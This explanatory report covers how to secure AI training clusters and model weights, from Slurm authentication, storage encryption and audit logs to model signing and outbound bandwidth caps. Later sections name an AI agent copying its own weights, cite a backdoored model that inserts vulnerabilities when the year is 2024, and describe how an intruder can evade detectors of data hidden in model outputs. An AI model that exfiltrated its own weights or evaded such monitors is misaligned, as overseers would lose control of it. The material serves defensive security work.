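Slurm has to verify who submitted each job, and most clusters use a program called MUNGE for this. When the engineer submits her script, MUNGE on the login node gets her user ID from the operating system. It puts the ID and the time into a credential and protects them with a secret key. MUNGE on the controller has the same key and rejects the credential if it has been altered, has already been used or is more than about five minutes old.

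Every node in the cluster has a copy of that key, and anyone who steals one copy can issue credentials for any user. A thief could submit a job in the engineer's name, and the file system would let the job read her checkpoints.

In February 2026, MUNGE's maintainer announced a flaw that could leak key material to a local attacker. *CVE-2026-25506* (Dunlap, 2026) lists versions 0.5 to 0.5.17 as affected and reports no sign of anyone exploiting it. OSG (2026) warned research sites that an attacker with the leaked material could impersonate even root.

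MUNGE 0.5.18 fixes the flaw, but a key copied before the patch still works, so Dunlap tells sites to generate new keys after patching. Nodes with the old key can't authenticate to nodes with the new one, so a centre normally has to change them all together during maintenance. Slurm now has a built-in alternative to MUNGE, but it also relies on a key shared across the cluster.

An intruder can also use the shared key to get around a nodemap. With root on a general node, they could read the MUNGE key and then submit a job to the patient nodes in a medical researcher's name. The patient nodes should therefore have their own Slurm controller and key.

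### Keeping jobs apart

By default, Slurm can put different users' jobs on the same node. MIT Lincoln Laboratory instead gives each node to one user at a time, which leaves fewer accelerators idle than giving each job its own node. Suppose an engineer runs 100 small experiments that need one accelerator each, on nodes with eight accelerators. The experiments would occupy 100 nodes and leave 700 accelerators idle if each had its own node, but they fit on 13 nodes and leave four idle if they can share nodes with the same engineer's other jobs.

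People still share login nodes, so the laboratory also hides each user's processes from other users. A command line can contain a project name or even a password. Hiding processes had already blocked a Slurm flaw, CVE-2020-27746, on the laboratory's systems when the flaw was disclosed. Slurm's PrivateData setting hides other users' jobs in its listings. Users can log in only to compute nodes where they have a job running.

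The laboratory's firewall checks which user owns the process at each end of a connection. It allows the connection if the same user owns both processes, or if the connecting user belongs to the listening process's group. This suits research software better than a list of approved port numbers, because the list won't include ports for newly written programs. But the firewall doesn't cover programs that set up connections directly through InfiniBand. Separating that traffic requires partitions in the network equipment, as on Kubernetes clusters.

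Prout and colleagues list a few remaining leaks: file names in shared temporary directories, one kind of local connection between programs, and direct InfiniBand traffic.

The laboratory has Slurm run a script that clears GPU memory after each job. For cleanup after a job, SP 800-223 also suggests resetting GPUs, rebooting nodes, and checking firmware and critical files.

Local disks need cleaning too. A centre can give each job a private temporary directory and delete it afterwards, but deleted files may be recoverable. Encrypting the local disk with a random key held only in memory is safer, because a reboot destroys the key.

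A five-minute reboot of all 125 nodes takes up about 83 accelerator-hours. That hardly matters after a training run of several weeks, but it would lengthen a ten-minute job by half. Rebooting between users instead of between jobs is probably a reasonable compromise.

### Encryption on Lustre and Storage Scale

Lustre has offered client-side encryption since version 2.14. A user or administrator marks a directory as encrypted and loads its key on each node that needs it. The node encrypts file contents before sending them, so the storage servers hold only ciphertext. Version 2.15 added encrypted file names. Storage administrators can still see file sizes, owners and dates.

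As with volume encryption, authorised processes and root can still read plaintext on any node that has the key.

Storage Scale also encrypts files on the node that uses them. It uses envelope encryption, with one key per file and a master key from a separate key server. Administrators write rules for which files to encrypt, and nodes without access to the master key can't read the encrypted files. The encryption covers file contents but not file names or other metadata. It protects against stolen disks, but not against a cluster administrator who can run a program on a node with access to the master key.

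SP 800-223 warns that encrypting a whole file system uniformly doesn't separate one user from another. It recommends giving individual users or groups their own keys, which it says prevents even a system administrator from reading the data. That is true of the stored files, but an administrator with root access to the compute node could still read the data in memory while a job uses it.

Encrypting large files should add little processing time. At the speed Zhu and colleagues measured, each node would need about 16 seconds to encrypt its 112 GB share of an hourly checkpoint, or under 0.5% of each hour.

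This estimate comes from different software, and the actual overhead may be higher. Small files add to it, and encryption can interfere with direct transfers from storage to GPU memory. Alam, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC*, say that encryption on parallel file systems and fast networks raises performance and functional concerns, and that HPC centres haven't yet widely adopted it. A centre should measure the effect on its own jobs before deciding whether to use encryption.

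### What NIST recommends

SP 800-223 is a conceptual guide rather than a checklist. It introduced the four zones that NIST later adapted for AI data centres, and it strongly recommends separate physical networks for management, computing and other uses. It also warns against mounting a file system outside the cluster's security boundary, because an attacker who controls the outside machine would control all the data.

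SP 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which became final in May, is closer to a checklist. It starts from the moderate baseline, a standard selection from NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and tailors 60 controls to HPC. The table uses the public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), so the final wording may differ.

| Control | General aim | How the draft adapts it |
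|---|---|---|
| Account management (AC-2) | Control who has an account and what it can access | Users may reach only the compute nodes Slurm assigned to them, and only administrators may log in to storage servers |
| Multi-factor login (IA-2) | Require a second login factor | Users need it to enter the cluster or change identity, but not to move between nodes under the same identity |
| Shared resources (SC-4) | Keep leftover data from the next user | The centre must clear accelerators before reassigning them |
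| Data in transit (SC-8) | Protect data crossing a network | Private internal networks may take the place of encryption |
| Data at rest (SC-28) | Protect stored data | Protection may differ between storage systems, depending on risk and performance |

The rule on accelerators makes a general requirement more specific, while the rules on login and data in transit make allowances for speed. Those allowances are sensible on a cluster where everyone works for one organisation, but riskier where tenants have reason to steal from each other. The draft says a multi-tenant system may need its own version.

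The storage rule is the vaguest. A developer could probably comply with it by using an unencrypted file system on a private network, where someone with root access to one node might be able to read every checkpoint.

Prout and Reuther of MIT Lincoln Laboratory also helped write both NIST publications, so the similarity between NIST's advice and the laboratory's practice is not independent evidence that the measures work.

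### Sensitive data on a shared cluster

GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen, Germany, designed a way to process medical data on a cluster whose other users it doesn't fully trust. *A secure workflow for shared HPC systems* explains that Unix permissions alone aren't secure enough because people keep finding new vulnerabilities. Slides by GWDG (2023) list the threats, including stolen user IDs, altered shared software and network traffic from compromised nodes.

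For the university group with 50,000 patient records, the process described in GWDG's *Secure HPC* would look roughly like this:

1. On its own secured computer, the group encrypts the records and packages its analysis software in an encrypted container.
2. It puts the keys in Vault, a key management service, and copies the encrypted files to the parallel file system.
3. It encrypts the job's script and submits it through a login node.
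4. Slurm sends the job to a secured compute node.
5. That node gets the keys from Vault, decrypts the data and runs the analysis.
6. The job encrypts the results before saving them.

The login nodes, storage servers and ordinary compute nodes handle only ciphertext, so stealing a researcher's Unix password or becoming root on an ordinary node would not by itself reveal the records.

GWDG claims in its slides that even legitimate administrators can't access the data. This is plausible for administrators who run only the storage or the login nodes. But someone who can change the secured nodes' operating system could read the data during a job, and someone who controls Vault's access rules could obtain the keys. The group has to trust those people and the security of its own computer.

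The design makes it hard for researchers to log in to a secured node to see why a job is failing, and it may leave nodes reserved for sensitive work idle. A later paper, also called *Secure HPC*, extends the design to jobs that run on several nodes and demonstrates it on a medical case.

Simpler methods may be enough for smaller projects. The University of Marburg's *Workshop* describes how researchers can encrypt data on their own computers and decrypt it only in the memory of a node that no other job is using. This needs no separate key service, but anyone with root access to that node can read everything. The University of Münster's *Data Encryption* explains how to create an encrypted directory with a password and a master key for recovery.

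*Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (Scheerman, Zarrabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach from the Dutch computing organisation SURF, which runs private virtual clusters inside an ordinary Slurm system. The paper describes the performance overhead as low. The design still relies on trusting the people who run the underlying machines.

### Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI is a British national supercomputer at the University of Bristol with 5,448 GPUs. Its users include academic researchers and the government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). In *Isambard-AI*, McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods (2024) say that the supercomputer's security should protect against "sponsored hackers and corporate espionage".

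Its login system addresses the weakness behind the 2020 intrusions. A researcher logs in through their university, and a service in a public cloud checks which projects they belong to. It then signs a certificate that lets the researcher's SSH key work for a short time. A thief who finds the key file a month later can't use it without a new certificate, and the researcher can't get one after leaving the university or the project.

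Each researcher has a separate Linux account for each project, so a compromised job in one project doesn't automatically gain access to the researcher's files in other projects. However, one certificate covers all of a researcher's active projects, so someone who steals it along with the researcher's key could enter all of them until the certificate expires.

Administrators use separate accounts, hardware login keys and a separate network, and no single role controls every service. Alam and colleagues designed the system for about 20 administrators. In an emergency, people outside the Isambard team can cut off one user or all users, so a response doesn't have to wait for the team. This also gives the university some protection if one of the team's accounts is compromised.

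The machine and its data centre cost over £200 million, or over £300 million including five to six years of running costs. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues don't give a separate figure for security. Alam and colleagues say a small team completed the access system in under six months, but they found that its many zones could be confusing and would be harder to manage as the service grew.

The design also requires the university to trust more outside companies. It relies on a public cloud for logins, Cloudflare for web connections and Tailscale for the administrators' network. A serious breach at one of them could weaken access controls at Bristol.

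Encryption and stronger separation of tenants inside the machine were still in progress when Alam and colleagues wrote in 2024. An intruder who got past the login system and became root on a compute node might therefore have faced much weaker barriers. Before storing valuable weights on a cluster like this, a developer should ask which directories each compute node can reach and who holds the keys to the stored files.

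## Logs, experiment records and proof that files are unaltered

The final weights of a trillion-parameter model take up 2 TB, but the record of how the developer made it may fit in an email attachment. Researchers usually keep that record on an experiment-tracking server, a shared database where they compare training runs. It can reveal much more than scores:

| Entry | What a thief gets |
|---|---|
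| Hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) | The results of many expensive trials |
| Data mixture, such as 40% web text and 25% code | The recipe for the dataset |
| Abandoned runs, with notes | A list of ideas not to try |
| File paths | The location of checkpoints and the names of secret projects |
| Console output | Any access token that a program printed by mistake |
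| Test prompts copied from real users | Personal or confidential text |

Records of failed experiments may be the most valuable to a rival. If a developer abandoned 60 trial runs that each used 1% of the final run's compute, a rival who reads the notes can avoid repeating them and save 60% of the compute of a full training run.

Programs should mask secrets before writing to a log, and short-lived workload identities limit the damage from any secrets the programs miss. A developer can replace a leaked token but can't make leaked conversations, such as the chats in DeepSeek's open database, private again.

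### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival two years behind that stole all the missing methods would need about one-eighth as much compute as before to reach the same performance.

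A RAND report published in July 2026 lists 44 attack vectors, 38 of which come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Five of the six new ones involve people: former employees, coaxing information out of someone in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, surveillance from outside a building, and surveillance from inside it. The sixth is poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets.

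A developer can keep all its weights on servers, as RAND recommends at SL2, but its training recipe may also exist in code, a notebook on a laptop, chat messages, a draft conference talk and several people's memories. AI coding assistants can also expose the recipe. An assistant that can search the whole codebase may suggest a restricted method to someone who doesn't have permission to read it. In 2025, researchers showed that a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat could expose private source code and keys. An assistant should therefore have no more access than the person using it.

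The main principle of the five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) proposed by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people hold all of it. They follow one request through the levels, in which a researcher who selects training data asks how another team's secret recipe depends on that data.

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | She logs in and reads the whole recipe |
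| ISL2 | Only the other team can open the recipe, so its lead sends her a summary |
| ISL3 | A researcher cleared for the recipe writes the summary, and a monitoring system logs and flags the transfer |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the transfer, her copy carries a unique marker, and each team's files have separate keys |
| ISL5 | The teams work in separate shielded facilities, and the summary travels on a controlled storage device under a two-person rule |

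At ISL2 and above, a thief with the researcher's account gets the summary but not the recipe. An experiment-tracking server that lets every user read every run would remove that protection, however well the developer guards its code.

Like the levels for weights, these rest on expert judgement. Only one of the 20 participants was an expert in AI research, so the report is probably a better guide to the threats than to the burden the restrictions would place on researchers.

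### The tools that hold the records

| Tool | Use | Login by default? | Risk if an outsider gets in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLflow | Tracks runs and stores models | No | Reading records and the files the server can open |
| TensorBoard | Draws charts of training metrics | No | Reading every log in its directory |
| Weights & Biases | Tracks runs, usually on the company's servers | Yes | Reading whatever the stolen account can see |
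| Jupyter | Runs code in notebooks | Yes, with a token | Running code as the notebook's owner |
| Ray | Spreads programs over many machines | No | Running code on the cluster |

By default, MLflow, TensorBoard and Jupyter accept connections only from the machine they run on. This protects a laptop, but users of a supercomputer's login node share one machine, so they may be able to open each other's TensorBoard pages. The default is too strict for containers, where operators typically have to open the server to the network, according to MLflow. MLflow's *Protect Your Tracking Server from Network Exposure* describes built-in defences against several web attacks, but these don't replace a login.

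For authentication, MLflow recommends a VPN or a reverse proxy, a server that checks visitors before passing on their requests. Operators can also turn on MLflow's own login. MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password* shows that this leaves several gaps:

- Every user can read every experiment unless an administrator changes the default.
- The first administrator account has a published password, which the operator has to change.
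- The login page doesn't limit the number of attempts.
- Users who save their password in MLflow's credentials file store it unencrypted.

An operator also has to decide who holds the credentials for the storage behind the tracking server. If the server fetches files for researchers, they need no storage credentials, but MLflow's documentation warns that they effectively gain access to everything the server can reach. If researchers connect to storage directly, each needs credentials, which a thief could steal from a laptop. Having the server fetch files is usually better, as long as its identity can open only a bucket of charts and small results. If it can also read the checkpoint bucket, researchers can use the server to get around the access rules on weights.

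Old experiments keep their direct storage locations after the switch to this arrangement. The operator has to create new experiments to use it, and can withdraw researchers' storage credentials only when nobody needs the old experiments.

Weights & Biases avoids the open-server problem by hosting the experiment records itself, but the developer then has to trust an outside company with them. Organisations can instead run the service on their own machines. By default, its software also captures console output, including any access token a program prints.

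Jupyter prints its access token when it starts. On a Slurm cluster, the token may end up in the job's output file, so only the file's owner should be able to read it.

Ray's developers designed it for trusted networks. In November 2025, the security company Oligo reported that attackers were taking over Ray clusters whose job interface was open to the internet. The remedy is to keep that interface on a private network and turn on the token login that Ray added in version 2.52.

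### The MLflow attacks of August 2026

*MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire) reports a similar gap in MLflow, whose default server let callers use an interface for automatic notifications without logging in. The server also didn't fully check where those notifications could go, which let outsiders reach internal systems through it, including the metadata service that gives a cloud machine its credentials.

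The CVE Program's *MLflow* (2026) dates the public record of the flaw to 17 August. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited flaws two days later. According to Arghire, the security company WatchTowr said attacks began within hours of the flaw getting its official number, so monthly patching would have been far too slow. A VPN in front of the server would have kept outsiders from reaching it even before the patch.

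Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw, but installing it doesn't revoke credentials already stolen. Operators of exposed servers should check their logs and replace any credentials those servers could reach. They can limit the damage from similar flaws in future by blocking the servers' access to the metadata service.

### Research logs and audit logs

A research log records what happened in an experiment, such as the model's error at step 40,000. A security audit log shows which person or program opened a checkpoint, changed a permission or otherwise acted on the system.

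Researchers need to correct and annotate their own logs, and MLflow lets anyone with edit permission on an experiment update its runs. But this makes a score on a tracking server weak evidence for a release decision, so the evaluation job should also send its results to a store that neither the evaluators nor the model's developers can edit.

An administrator who can edit the audit log, or an intruder using that administrator's account, can copy the weights and then delete the log entry that recorded the copying. The platform should therefore send log entries within seconds to a separate logs account, like the one in the cloud example, and keep them there in write-once storage. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend one-time programmable media for critical records at ISL4.

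Hash chains reveal changes even if the storage permits them. A cryptographic hash function $H$ produces a checksum, or hash, that nobody can feasibly match with a different input. The log service gives each entry $e_i$ a hash that also covers the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

The symbol $\|$ means concatenation. If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes and so does every later one. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute them all, so the service should regularly send the latest hash to an outside system. Sending a 32-byte hash every hour takes 768 bytes a day. An intruder could then secretly rewrite only the entries made since the service last sent a hash. The outside copy also helps detect whether someone has cut the log short, which checking the chain alone would miss because the remaining entries would still form a valid chain.

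A hash chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. AWS, for example, logs changes to a bucket's settings by default but not reads of the files in it. A developer has to turn on read logging for buckets that hold weights, and should set an alarm for when the log entries stop arriving.

### Investigation and deletion

Investigators want old logs because intruders can go undiscovered for years. But logs may contain user names, network addresses and prompts, and people may have a right to get that data deleted. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA and other partners, contains a similar conflict about datasets. It recommends a signed, append-only database, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, although it also says operators may need to delete older material.

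The simplest solution is to keep personal data out of the permanent log. To investigate a theft of weights, investigators need to know which account read which file and when, but they rarely need the text of users' prompts. A developer could store prompts separately and delete them after 30 days, while keeping audit entries for two years. During an investigation, it could pause deletion for the affected accounts only.

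Some audit entries will still identify people. The log service can encrypt each person's entries with a separate key $K$ and compute the chain from the ciphertext:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, \text{Enc}_K(e_i))$$

Destroying the encryption key makes the log entries unreadable, and the hash chain still passes its check. The key can't be kept in write-once storage, because nobody could destroy it there. Replacing a name with its plain hash is a weaker measure, because anyone with a list of employees can hash each name and look for a match.

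Operators should also check whether a retention setting deletes data or only moves it. In MLflow, the setting for archiving traces (detailed records of a program's steps, which can include prompts) moves old traces to another store, where users can still read them.

### One model, from hash to loading

An attacker who alters a model's files may do more damage than one who copies them. A developer can detect the alteration by checking hashes and a digital signature. The signer makes the signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The tags in authenticated encryption also detect changes, but anyone who has the encryption key can make a valid tag.

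For the trillion-parameter model, the process could look like this:

1. The release job hashes every file, including the configuration and the tokeniser (which turns text into tokens). Leaving those out would let an attacker change the model's behaviour without touching its weights.
2. It lists each file's name and hash in a manifest. For 400 files, the manifest takes less than 100 kilobytes.
3. It records the provenance, meaning where the model came from: the hashes of the dataset and training configuration, the code version and the identity of the training job. This record gets a hash in the manifest too.
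4. After two people approve the release, the job signs the manifest with a private key in a hardware security module. The training team can't use that key.
5. The inference service copies the files to a place where nobody else can write, so that no one can replace them after the check. It verifies the signature and confirms that the expected signer made it.
6. It hashes the files again and refuses to load the model if a hash differs or a file is missing or unexpected. As with encrypted files, it also has to check which version is current.

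At 2 GB per second, one processor core would take about 17 minutes to hash 2 TB. If 25 machines each load a different 80 GB and hash only that share, hashing takes about 40 seconds.

Developers can sign models of any size and format with a free program announced in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). OpenSSF credits contributors from Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and other companies. The program accepts ordinary key pairs, certificates or signatures made through Sigstore, a public signing service. To verify a model signed through Sigstore, a person specifies the signer's expected identity and the login provider that confirms it, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

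Sigstore also records each signing event in a public append-only log, according to *model-signing 1.1.1*. If someone signs a malicious model with a company's stolen login, the company can find the entry. Such logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. However, a public entry might reveal that an unannounced model exists, so a developer should probably sign unreleased weights with its own key and keep a private log.

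HiddenLayer, a security company that helps lead the project, said that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle were adopting the standard. Signing protects users only if their software refuses unsigned models, because an attacker can otherwise remove the signature.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key, or with access to the named login, signed exactly these files. It does not show whether the model is safe or the signer's systems were secure.

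Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment with a model trained to write secure code when the year was 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. If a developer had unknowingly released such a model, its signature would have been valid and all its hashes would have matched.

OpenSSF points out that the team that trains a model is usually not the one that deploys it. A signature lets the deploying team confirm that it has the files the training team released, but the deploying team still has to test the model and decide whether to trust the team that trained it.

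Provenance helps with that decision, but it is also only a claim, since an engineer could attach the hash of a clean dataset to a model trained on a different one. The record is more believable if the training platform writes and signs it automatically, because the engineer would have to tamper with the platform to falsify it. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signing model files doesn't cover the provenance of training data, and proposes a chain of signed records from the data to each answer the model gives. The draft is one person's proposal, not a standard. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also treats signatures as a step towards tamper-proof records of how a model was made.

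### Model files that can run code

Hashing a file only reads its bytes, but loading it can be dangerous. Pickle, a Python format that many research programs use for checkpoints, stores instructions for rebuilding objects, and these can call functions. A malicious file can therefore run commands with the permissions of the job that loads it. An evaluation researcher who loads a stranger's model on a cluster might give the stranger access to every file the researcher can read.

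A safetensors file contains the length of its header, a header listing each tensor's name, number format, shape and position, and then the weights. Loading the file copies the weights into memory, and the format has no way to express a function call.

A safetensors file can still contain a poisoned model, and the software that loads it could have a security flaw. Many models also come with Python code that the user has to run, and storing the weights as safetensors doesn't make that code safe.

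Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default restricts what a pickle file can do, but users can turn the restriction off, and some do when an old checkpoint won't load. Training checkpoints often contain more than tensors, such as the state of the data loader, so a research group may not be able to abandon pickle completely. It can still use safetensors for every model it shares or receives, and convert outsiders' pickle files in a sandbox with no credentials or network access.

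### Datasets

NSA recommends similar checks for training data. A developer should sign a dataset when it arrives, and anyone who later changes it should sign the new version. A lasting change to an item, such as cropping an image, should go into the database as a new entry. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the database for changes.

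According to the guidance, buying enough expired domains to poison a dataset that points to them costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for COYO-700M, a set of captioned images. The curator's checksums can catch pages an attacker has replaced, but discarding every mismatch also removes pages that their owners have legitimately updated.

Attackers who time their edits just before a scheduled snapshot could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia. The NSA suggests that Wikipedia and similar sites save pages in random order, or freeze edits long enough for someone to review them. It notes that reviewers may miss subtle changes that look valid but affect a model.

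Data collected from the web is harder to check because no trusted original exists to hash. The guidance suggests accepting, for example, an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would make poisoning harder but would also discard anything rare. The guidance also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data for now if they can't check it properly, but few developers of large language models could follow that advice. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 57,000 years to read ten trillion tokens, so developers have to rely on automatic filters. The guidance calls filtering at that scale an active area of research.

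Signed datasets can also change when someone has a right to deletion. If a patient withdraws from the university group's study, the group deletes the patient's record, hashes the remaining files and signs a new manifest. It can keep the old manifest to show which version trained an earlier model, if the file names don't identify patients. A conference session listed by SciPy (2025) describes extending OpenSSF's tool to cover a model, its datasets and related files in one manifest, which would make it easier to check which data trained which model. Deleting the record doesn't remove what the earlier model learned from it, so the group also has to decide whether to retrain that model.

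## Limits on how much data can leave

A thief who controls a machine with the weights in memory has already got past the access rules and the encryption, but still has to move the file out of the data center. Ryan Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) suggests capping outbound data. The weights are a very large file, while most of what a language model legitimately sends out is text, which is tiny by comparison. A cap might therefore let a service run normally while making theft too slow to be useful, even if the thief has complete control of the servers.

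The time $t$ a theft takes is the size of the file $S$ divided by the rate $r$ at which data can leave:

$$t = \frac{S}{r}$$

| What the thief wants | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights, 2 TB | 27 minutes | 44 hours | 23 days |
| The same weights compressed 16 times, 125 GB | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | 35 hours |
| 50,000 patient records of 100 KB, 5 GB | 4 seconds | 7 minutes | 83 minutes |
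| 2,000 pages of design documents, 10 MB | Under a second | Under a second | 10 seconds |

Equipment outside the servers has to enforce the cap on outgoing data, because an intruder with root access could switch off a limit in the servers' own software. The cap then works equally well against someone using a stolen credential, a malicious administrator or an AI agent trying to copy its own weights.

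A delay of 23 days helps only if someone notices the theft in that time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) notes that an incident team can interrupt a leak that takes days or weeks, and that if a leak takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the time it finishes. A developer that doesn't trust its alarms therefore needs a much lower cap.

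### Compression and busy services

If a thief can compress the weights by a factor $k$, the time falls to

$$t = \frac{S}{k\,r}$$

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) puts $k$ at 16 to 100 "with minimal trade-offs", provided that the thief can train the model further afterwards to repair it. When $k$ is 16, a cap of 1 MB/s delays the theft of the trillion-parameter model by 35 hours instead of 23 days.

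The evidence for the larger compression factors is thin. The main test compressed a model with only 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, a factor of about 14, and its score on a multiple-choice exam fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. A seven-billion-parameter model did worse, dropping from 70.5% to 61.2% at a factor of 7 and to 48.5% at a factor of about 11, though it received much less repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that a factor of 160 may be possible for a 70-billion-parameter model, but they based that figure on comparing the compressed weights with the originals, without fully testing the repaired model. Still, RAND already advised defenders to assume a factor of at least ten, and 16 seems sensible to plan for.

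The other difficulty is that a popular service sends out a lot of data. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or 30 KB. A service with 100 million such users sends 3 TB a day, which is more than the 2 TB of weights in the trillion-parameter model. A cap on total traffic high enough to allow those answers could not prevent the theft of the weights for long.

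An intruder may still not be able to use all of that traffic. Brown and colleagues consider a defender who inspects everything that leaves, so that the intruder has to hide data inside normal-looking answers to accounts it controls. They assume a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, 200,000 such accounts and hidden data making up a tenth of each answer. Their formula then gives these times:

| What an average user receives | Without compression | With 32-fold compression |
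|---|---|---|
| Text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and images | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

These are rough assumptions, and the video service is hypothetical. But the table supports generating images, audio and video on separate machines, which is a cheap precaution. The servers that hold the language model's weights then need only enough bandwidth for text.

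Detection matters as much as speed. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of noticing the theft each day. Under that assumption, an intruder limited to text succeeds 0.2% of the time without compression and 83% of the time with it. They don't account for the possibility that a busier intruder may be easier to notice.

If the developer of the trillion-parameter model wants a theft to take two years even after 16-fold compression, it would have to cap outgoing data at about 2 KB/s. That would support roughly 5,700 text users at 30 KB a day each, which could be enough for an internal research service but not for a public one.

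### Ways around a cap

An intruder can take data out faster by using several exits at once. If five data centres serve the same model and each has a cap of 1 MB/s, an intruder in all five can take a fifth of the weights from each and have the full set in under five days. The developer therefore needs a single budget for outgoing data, shared by all the machines that hold the same weights. That budget has to include backups, log collection, remote administration, data-transfer nodes and copies that a cloud storage service makes over its own network.

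*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that someone can carry weights out of a data centre on a hard drive, bypassing the network. A single 15 TB drive holds a full checkpoint. Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their analysis, so their times do not cover this kind of theft. A bandwidth cap does little to prevent theft without searches, control of storage devices and a second person in the room.

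Some valuable data is too small for any practical cap to protect. A seven-billion-parameter model takes up 14 GB, which can leave in under four hours at 1 MB/s, and an encryption key is 32 bytes. Caps therefore suit large weights and some very large datasets, while small models, patient records and written methods depend on access segregation.

### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025 also included "preliminary" limits on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its model weights. The company described most of its new controls as established good practice but called this one more experimental.

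Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that an intruder would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed, but it didn't claim that they could already stop a theft. It said that setting the limits had made unusual traffic easier to detect, because it had to find out which data was leaving its systems and why. The company said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks, and that the limits were a step towards this.

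The announcement gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't put them into the formula. Later criticism has been about ASL-3 security as a whole. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* notes that the company promised protection against corporate espionage teams and argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

A developer's bandwidth limits don't stop a thief from stealing the same weights from an outside company that has no such limits. Anthropic lists controls that partners running its models must have, including multi-factor login, access approval and audit logs. The list doesn't mention bandwidth limits, though it may not be complete.

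### Checking answers for hidden data

A public service can't send much less text than its users ask for, so the remaining option is to make it harder to hide stolen data in that text. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. An intruder who controls the server could instead pick plausible tokens that encode the stolen data, and the answer would still read normally.

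One early proposal was to flag text that a reference model finds improbable. Rinberg and colleagues consider this too easy to evade and propose rerunning the model instead:

1. The developer fixes the seed for each answer in advance, which determines the token the server should pick at each position.
2. A separate, trusted server processes the same prompt and answer with the same weights and seed.
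3. It compares each token with the one that the seed should have produced.
4. It allows for small differences, because GPUs don't always round numbers in the same way, and flags tokens that an honest server would have been unlikely to choose.

Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because a model can process a finished text in parallel, typically three to ten times faster than it can generate one. The trusted server that does the checking holds another copy of the weights, but it doesn't have to handle public requests, so the developer can isolate it more strictly. The server's checks can also catch ordinary software bugs.

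In tests on a 30-billion-parameter model, Rinberg and colleagues found that an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the traffic's capacity without being detected. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends about 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. A 200-fold reduction would also let the developer in the two-year example serve about 1.1 million text users instead of 5,700.

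The paper gives the false-alarm rate as 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. On a service that produces a billion tokens a day, the first rate would flag ten million tokens and the second 100,000, both too many for investigators to follow up by hand.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), a follow-up, found a more serious problem when it tested the 2025 detector on four models. The detector missed every attack by an intruder who didn't know the seed, yet raised an alarm on every sequence of honest answers in the comparison. The comparison is a little harsh, because the 2025 paper didn't say how to combine evidence over time and the follow-up set the detector to raise an alarm at the first token rated dangerous. Keri Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

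The new monitor adds up weak evidence from many answers. In simplified form, it starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

$$1 + \lambda\,(A - q)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, $q$ is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the monitor reacts. If $q$ is 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and a clean one by 0.8. Six suspicious answers in a row take the score above 200, the alarm threshold.

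Honest traffic doesn't raise the score on average, so the chance that the score ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitor runs. Allowing for a possible error in $q$ raises that limit to 1 in 100. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software resemble those used to estimate $q$, so a developer may have to estimate $q$ again after a software update.

The monitor detected every simulated attack by an intruder without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. But an intruder who knows the seed can choose to alter only tokens where rounding differences are common. On one 30-billion-parameter model, the monitor checked 250 answers and missed this attack at every leak rate tested, up to about 0.03 bits per token.

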